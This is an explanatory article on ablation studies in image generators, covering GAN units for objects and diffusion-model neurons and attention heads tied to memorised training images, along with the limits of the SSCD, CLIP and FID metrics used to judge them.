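With doors, they did the reverse and switched on 20 units at a single location. If the location was on a building, a door appeared whose size, angle and style suited that building. The same units produced no door in the sky or on a tree, where switching them on had less effect on later layers. The units are therefore sufficient for a door only in some surroundings, and a researcher who tested only walls would have missed this.

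The researchers checked image quality most carefully for another set of 20 units, which they chose by hand for being most active in images with visible flaws. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images by the features that an image classifier extracts from them. A lower score means the generated images are closer to real ones. Zeroing the 20 units lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17. People judged the edited image more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for random units. The generator can lose 20 units without breaking, but these scores don't cover the units for trees or windows.

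### Why chairs were harder to remove than curtains

In generated images of conference rooms, zeroing 20 units removed most of the pixels showing people, curtains or windows. Zeroing the units for tables or chairs made the furniture smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated it. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms.

Bau and colleagues suggest that how hard an object is to remove depends on how optional the generator has learned it to be. A conference room may or may not have curtains, but it almost always has chairs, so the generator may still add chairs based on the rest of the scene, even without their main units.

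The fixed limit of 20 units could also explain the difference. In the dining-room generator, 31 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables, and 65 units in the living-room generator matched sofas. If chairs depend on a similar number, zeroing 20 left many of their units running. Zeroing more units until the chairs vanished, then checking whether the room remained intact, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

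A drop in an object's pixel count can also overstate what the generator has lost. In some scenes, paintings replaced the windows, so the generator still put something similar on the wall. The segmentation network can mislabel distorted images too. It labelled parts of an older GAN's distorted bedrooms as sky or buildings, so an ablation that distorts an image could appear to remove or add objects.

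### Neurons that stop a copy

Some diffusion models reproduce images from their training data. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible, using 500 captions that make Stable Diffusion v1.4 do this. For some captions, the model copies the training image almost exactly, whatever noise it starts from. For the rest, it copies a template, such as the layout of a phone case, and varies the details.

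The NeMo method works on one caption at a time. It zeroes neurons with unusually high or low activations, adding more until the results of the first denoising step are no longer too similar across random starts. It then switches the neurons back on individually and leaves off only those that must stay off to prevent the copy. The median number left off was 4 for exact copies and 21 for templates, and a single neuron was enough for 28 captions.

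These counts don't measure how many neurons the copying relies on. If the copying needs several neurons at once, as an AND gate needs all its inputs, removing any one of them stops it, and the method discards the others.

The researchers measured copying with SSCD, a score from a network trained to recognise copied images. For exact copies, zeroing the chosen neurons lowered the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09. Zeroing the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. CLIP similarity, which measures how well an image matches its caption, fell only from 0.32 to 0.31. On ordinary captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, FID hardly changed even when they zeroed 750 neurons.

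This is good evidence that the copying depends on those neurons when the model receives the original caption. Hintersdorf and colleagues wrote that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out, but still concluded that removing the neurons mitigates memorisation permanently.

### How the copies came back

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), a team that included everyone behind *Finding NeMo*, later challenged that conclusion in *Finding DoRI*. They left the ablated model's weights unchanged and used 50 steps of gradient descent to adjust the original caption's text embedding to make the model reproduce the training image.

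They also tested a method from *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024), which uses the Wanda selector to remove 1% of the weights in certain feed-forward layers. An image counted as copied if at least one of ten attempts had an SSCD similarity above 0.7.

| Model and images | Copied with the original caption | Copied with an altered embedding |
|---|---|---|
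| NeMo's neurons zeroed, memorised images | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda's weights removed, memorised images | 0% | 72% |
| Intact model, images not memorised | 0% | 0% |

The last row matters because, with enough optimisation, an embedding could itself describe almost any picture. It has 59,136 numbers, more than the 16,384 in the compressed image that the model produces. Kowalczuk and colleagues confirmed this by reproducing 100 ordinary photographs after 1,000 steps. Images that the model had not memorised typically needed about 500 steps, whereas a single step restored 73% of the copies after NeMo's ablation, so the model must have kept most of what it needed to draw them.

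The design of the value layers suggests why the ablation was easy to get around. Each neuron's output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Zeroing four neurons leaves hundreds in the same layers, and a different embedding can make those produce a similar signal. NeMo was repeated on the new embeddings, but after five rounds, further altered embeddings still restored 99% of the copies.

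These embeddings don't correspond to any known prompt, and a search for real words that would restore the copies failed. The ablation may therefore protect against ordinary users, but it offers much less protection when anyone can download the model and supply embeddings directly.

Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that memorisation is not local at all. Starting from 100 random points, they found 100 widely scattered embeddings that all produced the same image. The activations for these embeddings differed about as much as those for captions of different images. Each of the two selection methods also chose different weights for different embeddings.

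Different embeddings are almost guaranteed to produce different activations in the value layers, because those layers read the embedding directly. The researchers found large differences in other layers too, but they compared activations only at the first denoising step, so the activations that lead to a copy could still converge at later steps. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports that memorised images produce "spiky" activations concentrated on a few neurons. Kowalczuk and colleagues cite this idea to explain why so many embeddings work, because an embedding only has to steer the model into that state.

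Training all the model's weights to produce different images in response to altered embeddings did remove the copies. Afterwards, new altered embeddings restored only 2% of them, and FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. More thorough removal is therefore possible, but this result doesn't show where the model stored the images, since changing every weight would also change any small group of weights that held them.

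The experiments show that an ablation can stop a behaviour on every tested prompt by blocking just one of the ways the model produces it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) similarly distinguishes methods that steer a model away from a concept from methods that destroy the model's ability to produce it. To tell these apart, a researcher has to search for other inputs that bring the behaviour back and, for comparison, run the same search on something the model never learned.

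### The case for a few attention heads

In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (November 2026), Lian, Cai and colleagues defended the view that memorization is localised in a small number of attention heads. They scored each cross-attention head by how much its attention pattern changes when the model receives a caption instead of an empty prompt. In the first four cross-attention layers, weakening the three highest-scoring heads per layer greatly reduced copying. Weakening three random heads per layer reduced it moderately, and weakening the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect.

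They then developed a milder intervention that removes only the part of a head's output linked to the caption. The table shows its effect in different layers of Stable Diffusion v1.4.

| Layers changed | Similarity to training image (SSCD) | Match to caption (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.301 |
| 0–3 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| 4–7 | 0.426 | 0.269 |
| 8–11 | 0.441 | 0.293 |
| 12–15 | 0.396 | 0.297 |

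Changing layers 4–7 weakened the match to the caption almost as much as changing layers 0–3 did, but it prevented far less copying. A general loss of attention to the caption therefore can't explain why changing layers 0–3 prevented copying.

The chosen heads contain 77% of NeMo's neurons in those four layers. Each layer has eight heads, so three random heads would contain about 38%. The two methods partly agree on where the original caption has its effect. But Lian and colleagues used known captions in these tests, so the results don't show whether an altered embedding could restore the copies through other heads.

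Part of the cause may arise before the image network. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) traces much of the copying to the padding that fills up short prompts. CLIP gives these padding tokens nearly the same vector as the token that ends the prompt, so the image network receives that vector many times. If so, the heads and neurons may pass on an exaggerated signal that comes from CLIP.

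### What the image measures miss

A low SSCD score can mislead because a ruined image doesn't resemble the training image either. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) warns that steering a model too hard away from a memorised image can cause "fidelity collapse", in which pictures lose their structure or their relevance to the prompt. SSCD can also miss partial copies, a weakness that *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found in existing methods generally. When Kowalczuk and colleagues altered the embeddings for template images after NeMo's ablation, comparing whole images identified 24% as copies, while comparing only the foregrounds identified 35%.

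CLIP similarity can show that a picture no longer fits its prompt, but it can't detect copying, since a perfect copy fits its own caption well. It is also an average, so it can hide severe damage to a few images. If 1% of images fell from a typical score of 0.30 to zero, the average would fall by only 0.003.

FID is even less sensitive to rare damage. For a single feature with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it reduces to

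$FID = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$

Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the intact model's images. If an ablation shifts it by 5 in every image, the FID between the old and new images is 25. If the ablation shifts it by 5 in only 1% of images, the mean rises to 0.05 and the standard deviation to about 1.12, giving an FID of about 0.016. Making the damage 100 times rarer therefore reduces the score by a factor of about 1,500.

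This matters for NeMo because one of its neurons is linked to several memorised podcast covers. If zeroing that neuron spoiled all podcast covers, a test on everyday photographs would probably not reveal the damage.

Kowalczuk and colleagues looked for such concentrated damage after removing more weights with Wanda. The intact model has an FID of 14.44 and a CLIP similarity of 0.33.

| Weights removed | Copied with an altered embedding | FID | CLIP similarity |
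|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 16.86 | 0.34 |
| 3% | 32% | 20.37 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 8% | 25.53 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 1% | 37.34 | 0.31 |

Removing 10% of the weights nearly eliminated the copies. On paraphrases of the memorised captions, CLIP similarity fell from 0.37 to 0.33, which alone would suggest little harm, but FID between the images before and after pruning was about 81, which indicates a much larger change. Some of that change may be desirable, because paraphrases can also trigger copies, but the researchers' example images show damage to ordinary concepts as well.

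Classifying images individually avoids some of the problems with averages. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) flattened the attention of selected heads and classified each result as fixed, unchanged or degraded. Changing one head stopped the copying for 388 of 500 memorised captions, but the researchers tried every head and counted a caption if any head worked. Changing two or three heads at once fixed more captions and degraded few images.

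The same study tested prompts for which the model draws one requested object and leaves out another. Changing a single head fixed 45% of these cases in Stable Diffusion v1.4. Changing more heads fixed few additional cases and mostly produced degraded images.
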